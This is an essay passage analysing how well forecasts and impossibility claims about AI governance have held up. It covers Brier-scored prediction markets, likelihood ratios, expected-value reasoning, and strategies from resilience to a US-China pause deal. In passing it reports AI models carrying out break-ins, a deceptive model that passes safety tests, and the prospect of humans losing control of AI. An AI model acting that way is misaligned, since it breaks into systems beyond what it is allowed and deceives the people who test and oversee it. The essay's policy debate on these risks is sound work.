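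The full record in State of AI Report (2026) helps explain some of the failures. The report counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among its predictions on all subjects since 2018, and attributes the misses more to timing than to direction. In 2018 it predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the trade war between America and China within a year. It recorded a miss in 2019, three years before Washington imposed chip controls. A claim in 2018 that this would never happen would have seemed right at first but later proved wrong.

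Matthew Barnett's larger prediction also has years left before its deadline. Soon after President Biden's executive order on AI safety in October 2023, Barnett argued in *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* that substantial regulation would probably come without special effort from people worried about AI. He was responding to stories in which nobody reacts until it is too late, which he said assumed an inattentive humanity. He gave a 60 to 90% chance that the United States would adopt sensible requirements for detecting deception in the most powerful models before 2035. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, had told Barnett he did not expect any testing rule "robust to deceptive alignment". Both forecasts could come true, because a government could require sensible tests that a deceptive model still passes.

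Trump revoked Barnett's leading example, the Biden executive order, on his first day back in office. Metaculus' *Will the Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development* (2024) had asked whether a president would revoke or materially amend the order before November 2028. The forecast had reached 88.5% by then.

### Forecasts with probabilities

Forecasting platforms provide the probabilities that most speakers leave out. On Metaculus, people enter their estimates and the site combines them. On Manifold, they bet play money, and the market price serves as the probability.

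A forecast made months before a question resolves is a better test of skill than the final forecast, because by the end the answer is often known. Metaculus' *Will California Senate Bill 1047* (2024) ended at 1% and resolved No. Metaculus' *Will the EU AI Act implement regulations on foundation models?* (2023) ended at 99% and resolved Yes in July 2024, four months after the European Parliament approved the Act by 523 votes to 46 (Meyer, 2024, *Here’s what’s in the EU AI Act, which just got approved*).

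The Brier score measures how far a forecast was from the result. It is the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome, where 1 means that the event happened and 0 that it didn't. In January 2025, Manifold's *Will California pass an AI Safety bill in 2025?* stood at 51%. Newsom signed SB 53 that September, so the score is

(0.51 − 1)² = 0.24.

A perfect forecast scores 0, and someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25. Entropic Thoughts' *ACX 2024 Prediction Contest Halfway Review* (2024) puts the best forecasters at about 0.1.

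Four other questions have a usable early forecast. Manifold's *Will the U.S. create a new federal agency to regulate AI* was about the idea behind Altman's licensing agency. Manifold's *Will the US regulate AI development by end of 2025?* covered a law or order meant to ban companies from publishing dangerous frontier models. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates or authorizes* could resolve yes only if a statute set binding rules for AI systems or their development. The fourth question was about New York.

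| Question | Early forecast | Result | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AI safety law in 2025 | 51%, January 2025 | Yes | 0.24 |
| New York AI safety law in 2025 | 25%, January 2025 | Yes, if the RAISE Act counts | 0.56 |
| New federal AI agency by the end of 2024 | 13%, September 2024 | No | 0.02 |
| Federal limits on dangerous frontier models by the end of 2025 | 43%, during 2024 | No | 0.18 |
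| Federal statute regulating AI before 2026 | About 4%, May 2025 | No | 0.00 |

The average score is 0.20, only a little better than saying 50% every time. Forecasters slightly underestimated change overall, expecting a total of 1.4 changes when there were two. They underestimated the two states, expecting about 0.8 laws when the states passed two in total, but overestimated the federal government, expecting 0.6 changes when it made none.

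With only five questions, this is weak evidence. Even if the three federal forecasts were perfectly calibrated and independent, there would be about a 48% chance of no change. The California price came from about ten traders, and it had fallen to 47% by June 2025, three months before Newsom signed.

Traders did better on SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed. In the discussion of *Why do people think there's a ~50% chance that Newsom will veto*, one participant was puzzled by the 50% figure because Newsom usually vetoed about 15% of bills. Shortly before the deadline, the price in Manifold's *Which action will Governor Newsom take regarding SB 1047?* implied a 77% chance of a veto. Information about this bill was a better guide to the outcome than Newsom's usual veto rate.

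AI may also be harder to forecast than other subjects. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* describes an analysis in which Vasco Grilo scored Metaculus on 1,373 yes-or-no questions against a simple formula based on how often similar events had happened. Metaculus beat the formula by 1.25 points across all questions but by 0.88 on the 56 about AI. The AI questions cover technology as well as policy, and Alexander notes that Metaculus may have asked harder questions about AI.

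Metaculus' open question *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* resolves yes only if the U.S. imposes a new safety obligation on private companies during 2026, based on a model's general capability. In May, reports that the White House was considering compulsory vetting of new models raised the price on Manifold's *[ACX 2026] Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute* by about 12 points. The June order was milder, giving companies a 30-day window to submit models voluntarily, according to German Marshall Fund's *A Tap on the Brakes?* (2026). *How AI’s Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (Liu, 2026) correctly calls it the first federal review framework for frontier models, but because the framework is voluntary, it doesn't create the obligation that the Metaculus question requires. By July, 820 forecasters on Metaculus put the chance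 at 21%.

### What the sample cannot show

These claims are a skewed sample of what people have said about AI governance, because they concern measures that drew enough attention for someone to write down a prediction and someone else to quote it. AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) counts one state AI law in 2016, 49 by 2023 and 131 by 2024, and legislators introduced many more bills that did not pass. A complete record would contain many more dull impossibility claims that held, and probably many forgotten predictions of success that failed.

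Some of the 30 settled claims also overlap, so they are not 30 independent tests. Gao's claim and Semafor's summary failed in part because of the same two pauses, and three claims about autonomous weapons depend on the absence of the same treaty. Most of the failures are final, but a claim that held could still fail later, for example if a ban that has not passed by December 2026 passes in 2028.

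The overall failure rate of 30% is therefore not a reliable estimate of the share of all impossibility claims that fail, or of the chance that the next one will. Half of the settled claims have no named speaker, and splitting one sweeping claim into three would change the rate even if the outcomes stayed the same. The table also cannot be used to rank experts against amateurs, because few speakers appear more than once.

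The comparison group is weaker still. It has only eleven settled predictions, and several were graded by the people who made them. Published scorecards can also be incomplete. In October 2023, TIME listed the State of AI Report's forecasts for the following year, including one that the EU's AI Act would not become a widely adopted model for regulation, but the report's own list of graded predictions omits that forecast.

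## How much weight a feasibility argument deserves in safety strategy

Before ChatGPT, most people who feared that AI might kill everyone made little effort to slow it down. Scott Alexander explained why in *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, an August 2022 post on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. The title refers to an imagined world in which Exxon and Greenpeace go to the same parties, which is roughly how he saw the AI companies and the people working on safety.

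He wrote that a shaming campaign would hurt the companies most susceptible to shame, which he took to be DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and let Facebook take the lead. American regulation might slow Facebook as well, but it would not bind China. Safety researchers could also lose their funding inside the leading companies, their access to the newest models and the goodwill of the AI researchers they hoped to recruit. He considered an agreement with China, but thought it "sounds really hard". When he said so to people who work on AI policy, they asked whether it was harder than technical alignment, the problem of getting a machine to do what its makers want when it is much smarter than they are, and he conceded the point.

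Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, argued from the same comparison. People had spent a decade and a half trying to design a benevolent machine that could take over the world, she wrote, and when that proved hard, they dismissed coordination as too ambitious. She was most confident that nobody should apply "such different standards of ambition" to the two kinds of work. She also described a habit of treating any force above zero as unlimited. People count a delay as no delay if AI can't be stopped forever, and they call a rule worthless if it would miss some dangerous projects.

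Grace listed valuable technologies that people have held back. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Hardly any country pursues human cloning, even without an explicit agreement. These examples are good evidence that restraint is common, but weaker evidence that rivals will show it, because a country that went without a strep vaccine did not have to fear that its enemies would get one first.

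Grace and Alexander disagree less than it may appear. In March 2023, Alexander asked readers in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 268* to stop citing his post as an argument against slowing AI, writing, "I'm not against it." He had meant to summarise the objections, but some readers took the summary as his own view.

A reader who had seen a draft of Grace's essay reviewed it about a year and a half later. He thought it had probably been very influential and that most of its arguments were good, but he also thought his hesitation at the time was partly justified. Since then he had watched people campaign against AI over lost jobs, copyright and disinformation, objections that would also apply to a lot of technology he considered harmless. His doubts were about the downsides of a campaign to slow AI, not whether it could succeed.

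Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, asks why a pause in AI development would be hard to coordinate. Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei all say that AI could be catastrophic, and all are building it. If the four decided together to pause, she asks, would they really be unable to persuade the other people they needed, work out enforcement, or contact China's leader? They would face some specific obstacles. Competitors who agree to stop may face an antitrust suit, and the Chinese leadership distrusts American calls to slow down. But lawyers and diplomats can work on these problems, whereas "it's an arms race" is too general for anyone to do much about.

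### What an impossibility claim is worth as evidence

Suppose someone thinks a measure has a 50% chance of happening and then hears an expert call it impossible. How much they should lower their estimate depends on how often people say this about measures that later happen, compared with measures that don't.

In an invented example, ten measures happened and ten did not. Critics had called four of the first ten impossible, and seven of the second ten. The likelihood ratio is 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57. If a measure had a 50% chance of happening before critics called it impossible, its odds fall from 1:1 to about 0.57:1, which is a probability of about 36%.

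| Chance before the claim | After one claim | After two independent claims |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6% | 3.5% |
| 50% | 36% | 25% |
| 80% | 70% | 57% |

On these numbers, an impossibility claim is useful evidence but far from conclusive. The absence of a claim is also evidence: if nobody had called the measure impossible, the likelihood ratio would be 0.6/0.3, and the estimated chance of success would rise from 50% to 67%. For a single claim to lower that estimate from 50% to 5%, critics would need a much better record, such as calling 95 of every 100 failures impossible but only 5 of every 100 successes.

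The right-hand column needs care because critics read each other. If ten commentators say that China would never agree, but nine of them got the idea from the first, their statements should count as roughly one claim.

A collection of impossibility claims cannot provide real numbers to replace the invented ones. It can show what share of the claims failed, which here is about three in ten of the settled ones. Estimating the likelihood ratio requires a list of governance measures, including those that nobody called impossible.

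A listener can often check the stated obstacle instead of the speaker's record. Knowing that the Geneva weapons conference needed consensus and that Russia opposed a treaty was a better basis for a forecast than any tally of pundits' predictions. The likelihood ratio is most useful when the speaker gives no reason, or gives one the listener cannot check.

### When a long shot is worth the effort

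A measure that is unlikely to succeed can still be worth working on. The usual rule is to multiply the measure's value by how much the effort would raise its chances, then subtract the cost.

A hypothetical small team could spend a year working on a treaty worth 1,000 units of whatever the team cares about, raising its chances of success from 3% to 4%. That gain is worth 10 units, so if the year's work uses up 4, the team comes out 6 ahead. Working on the treaty is therefore better than doing nothing, even though the treaty will almost certainly fail.

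But the same team could spend the year on a whistleblower law worth only 60 units and raise its chances from 40% to 70%. That gain is worth 18 units, or 14 after costs. The team should choose the law, even though the treaty is more than sixteen times as valuable. It should switch to the treaty only if it could raise the treaty's chances by more than 1.8 percentage points.

A feasibility argument can therefore be a good reason to rank a strategy lower without showing that the strategy is impossible. Advocates who answer every such argument by citing the size of the stakes ignore what else their people could be doing. The same reasoning counts against working on measures that would pass anyway. Matthew Barnett's forecast that substantial regulation would come without special effort is, if correct, a reason to work on something else. A whole movement, unlike a single team, can put most of its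 people on measures that are likely to pass and a few on long shots that nobody else is working on.

The AI Futures Project's Plan A, released on 9 July 2026 according to Axios' *First look* (2026), would delay superintelligence until 2040 through a verified deal between the United States and China. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, report that the group gives the plan, or something like it, a 5 to 20% chance of happening. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15% even if the plan happens. Without a deal, he thinks humans are more likely than not to lose control of AI.

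Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 50% without a deal and 15% with one. A campaign that made the deal one percentage point more likely would cut the risk by 0.35 percentage points. If catastrophe means that everyone dies, that would save 28 million lives on average. Someone who thinks a deal would cut the risk from 1% to 0.3% would still expect the same campaign to save about 560,000 lives. Almost any campaign passes this test, so it doesn't help much in choosing between them.

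Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, reject this kind of calculation in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and a poker player can work out the odds from the rules of the game. For an AI catastrophe there are no similar past events and no precise model, so forecasters' estimates differ by orders of magnitude. They add that restrictions meant to prevent a disaster could make one more likely. They prefer policies that remain useful, or at least harmless, even if the assumptions behind them are wrong.

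Asking whether a forecast rests on a good set of past cases is a sensible check on any plan whose appeal depends on one very large number. But when Narayanan and Kapoor call some policies "infeasible to enforce", they are also making a forecast, and nobody has a good set of past cases for it either. Funders still have to decide how to divide their money, even if they refuse to estimate probabilities.

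### Claims that help make themselves true

Claiming that something is impossible can also make it less likely to happen. In *The AI Safety Debates with Zvi Mowshowitz*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, one speaker said that people do not try to coordinate because they assume they cannot, and called this "one of the biggest barriers to coordination".

A simple game in Grace's 2022 essay shows how this could happen. Two players each decide whether to build a dangerous AI, which costs one unit. A player who builds alone takes ten units from the other, unless the AI destroys everything, in which case both lose ten. If there is a 50% chance of destruction whenever anyone builds, your average payoffs are:

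| | The other player holds back | The other player builds |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 0 | −10 |
| You build | −1 | −6 |

Suppose two governments are each deciding whether to build or hold back. Each does best by copying the other, but holding back is the better choice only for a government that is more than 80% sure the other will hold back too. At first both are 85% sure, so both hold back. Then commentators argue that neither will ever stop, and each government's confidence in the other falls to 75%. Both now build, which makes the commentators appear to have been right all along.

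With Grace's payoffs, a player's beliefs about the other matter only when the chance of destruction is between 45% and 90%. Below that range, each player gains by building whatever the other does, and above it, each does better by holding back even if the other builds. Gan finds something similar in a more detailed model, where mutual racing remains an equilibrium even when the United States and China could sustain a pause, since neither country would gain by stopping alone.

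An impossibility claim is more likely to be self-fulfilling if the people who hear it are those whose choices decide the outcome, such as funders, negotiators and the heads of rival companies. Many impossibility claims are not self-fulfilling. Russia's delegates, for example, would have blocked a weapons treaty in Geneva however hopeful the campaigners were.

In *Political Feasibility* (2012), Pablo Gilabert and Holly Lawford-Smith distinguish hard constraints from soft ones. Hard constraints are logic and the laws of nature, and a proposal that violates one is infeasible. Soft constraints are economic, institutional and cultural. They make success less likely, but people can change them over time. If a proposal faces only soft constraints, its feasibility is a matter of degree and depends on how likely people would be to succeed if they tried, which is separate from whether they will try.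 Gilabert and Lawford-Smith also ask whether people can reach an outcome from where they are now and whether it would last, and a pause might pass either test but fail the other.

Very few impossibility claims about AI governance rest on a hard constraint. A Senate majority, a consensus rule and Chinese distrust of American motives are all soft constraints, which people may be able to change. A proposal that is infeasible this year can therefore still give people a reason to start removing the obstacles to it. But soft constraints can be very hard to remove, and an advocate can always say that enough effort would remove them. The claim that a proposal could be made feasible deserves the same questions as the claim that it is impossible, namely who would have to change what, and by when.

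This distinction is most useful for preparation. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Alexander cites the economist Milton Friedman's view that real political change happens only in a crisis, and that whoever has a plausible plan ready then will shape the future. Alexander expects the monitoring equipment for Plan A to take one or two years to develop, and he has recommended grants to organisations working on it. If a scare made a treaty politically possible for six months, a government that began the engineering only then would finish too late. Scher and colleagues likewise offer their draft treaty as an end goal that governments could approach in stages.

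The White House accord of September 2026 fits Friedman's description fairly well. After a summer of break-ins by AI models, six companies signed the draft that Mark Zuckerberg had circulated. By then, people who wanted stricter terms needed to have a short draft that a president would sign.

A crisis can also make a treaty less likely. After an attack by hackers using AI, a government may decide it needs stronger AI of its own and race harder. The value of preparing for a treaty therefore depends on how likely a crisis is and how likely people are to blame the technology rather than a foreign enemy. Campaigners can influence what people blame by making their case before a crisis.

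### Resilience, deterrence, a ban or a deal

Narayanan and Kapoor give the most developed argument that a whole family of policies cannot work. They call these policies nonproliferation, meaning any attempt to limit who can get powerful AI, whether through chip controls, licences or bans on publishing model weights. They argue that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, and that even an expensive training run is cheap for a government. As costs fall, monitoring has to cover more and more computers, and eventually only draconian measures could enforce the restrictions. Relying on a few guarded models also means that a single leak can undo the whole defence.

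They would invest in resilience instead, preparing society to absorb attacks and accidents whatever their source. Examples include early warning systems, better cyberdefence for hospitals and power grids, and screening of orders for synthetic DNA. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they point out that the internet became safer because companies paid people to report flaws, tested software automatically and issued patches faster, not because anyone restricted access to computers. They estimate that nonproliferation can delay the spread of a dangerous capability by a few months at most, because freely available models follow closely behind the best ones.

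This argument is strong against trying to keep an existing capability secret for long, but weaker against limits on building the next one. Narayanan and Kapoor say that AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium, but training a frontier model still takes thousands of chips from a few suppliers. Resilience would also help less against a model that its own developer cannot control, a danger they regard as speculative. The AI Futures Project disagrees with them about how fast AI will advance and how strange it will be, and disputes six of their theses in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*.

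Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect superintelligence but reject a moratorium in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that armed forces want the abilities a moratorium would forbid, such as hacking, and that rivals who cannot check on each other would continue in secret. They would instead rely on deterrence. If one country tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and, if necessary, by bombing the data centres. They call this standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction" and think great powers would reach it without a formal agreement.

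Critics reply that spies might miss the project, that a government could put its data centres under a mountain, and that a rival might not risk a war over them. The first objection is about verification, since a country cannot deter a project it has not detected. Hendrycks and his co-authors see the same weakness in a moratorium. Deterrence has the advantage that spying, unlike inspection, does not require the other country's consent. Its drawback is that a mistake about what a rival is training could start a war.

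Supporters of a ban think the main obstacle is that leaders are not yet convinced of the danger. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that countries would not refuse "if they understand the threat", because no leader wants to die. It says that people who expect a country to cheat are imagining a leader who sees a 95% chance of wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. The page accepts that treaty members might have to use military force against countries that cheat anyway, and it cites the American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 as a precedent.

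The reasoning about incentives is sound. In Grace's game, a leader who put the danger at 5% would build regardless of what others did, and one who put it at 95% would never build. But this means a treaty is only as feasible as persuading several governments that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. Donald Trump dismisses such fears, and even leaders who take the danger seriously may put it low enough that racing still looks attractive.

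Plan A requires less agreement about the danger. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction", though one plausible enough to aim for. *AI 2040* assumes that America acts wisely but requires every other country to behave realistically. It argues that China would agree because it is behind, so an enforced tie would improve its position. It also plans for the deal to break down. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, was in trouble by 2023 and expired in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Plan A therefore aims to finish its work within about a decade.

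The proposed deal also borrows from deterrence. Each country would build its new data centres where the other could destroy them without killing anyone. America might build in Mongolia, for example, and China in Canada. If the deal collapsed, neither side would keep the computing power it had added in the meantime.

Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argues that Chinese developers rely heavily on American advances, so slowing America would slow China as well. Only one government has to act first, so this plan is easier to adopt than a treaty. In Gan's model, however, some domestic rules that make the leader's own AI safer increase the total risk of catastrophe if the follower keeps racing. These rules slow the leader late in the process, when the follower can catch up and both have very capable models.

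Alexander once asked readers to stop citing him as an authority against slowing AI. A little over three years later, he supports Plan A and helped write some of it. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, he also wrote that the effect of safety rules on that race is "too small to matter".

People who disagree about these strategies can still want some of the same first steps. The AI Futures Project's list of smaller measures includes whistleblower protections and more AI expertise in government. Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend both, because these measures would help however AI develops. A funder who cannot decide between the grand strategies could reasonably start with them.

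Kapoor and Narayanan admit that even these steps have a feasibility problem. When they wrote in 2026, the federal government had taken no concrete action even on measures that both camps supported, such as transparency and auditing. Resilience requires Congress to provide money, agencies to work together, and thousands of schools, hospitals and utilities to fix their own defences. Kapoor and Narayanan suspect that restrictions on AI companies look attractive partly because a president can impose them alone.
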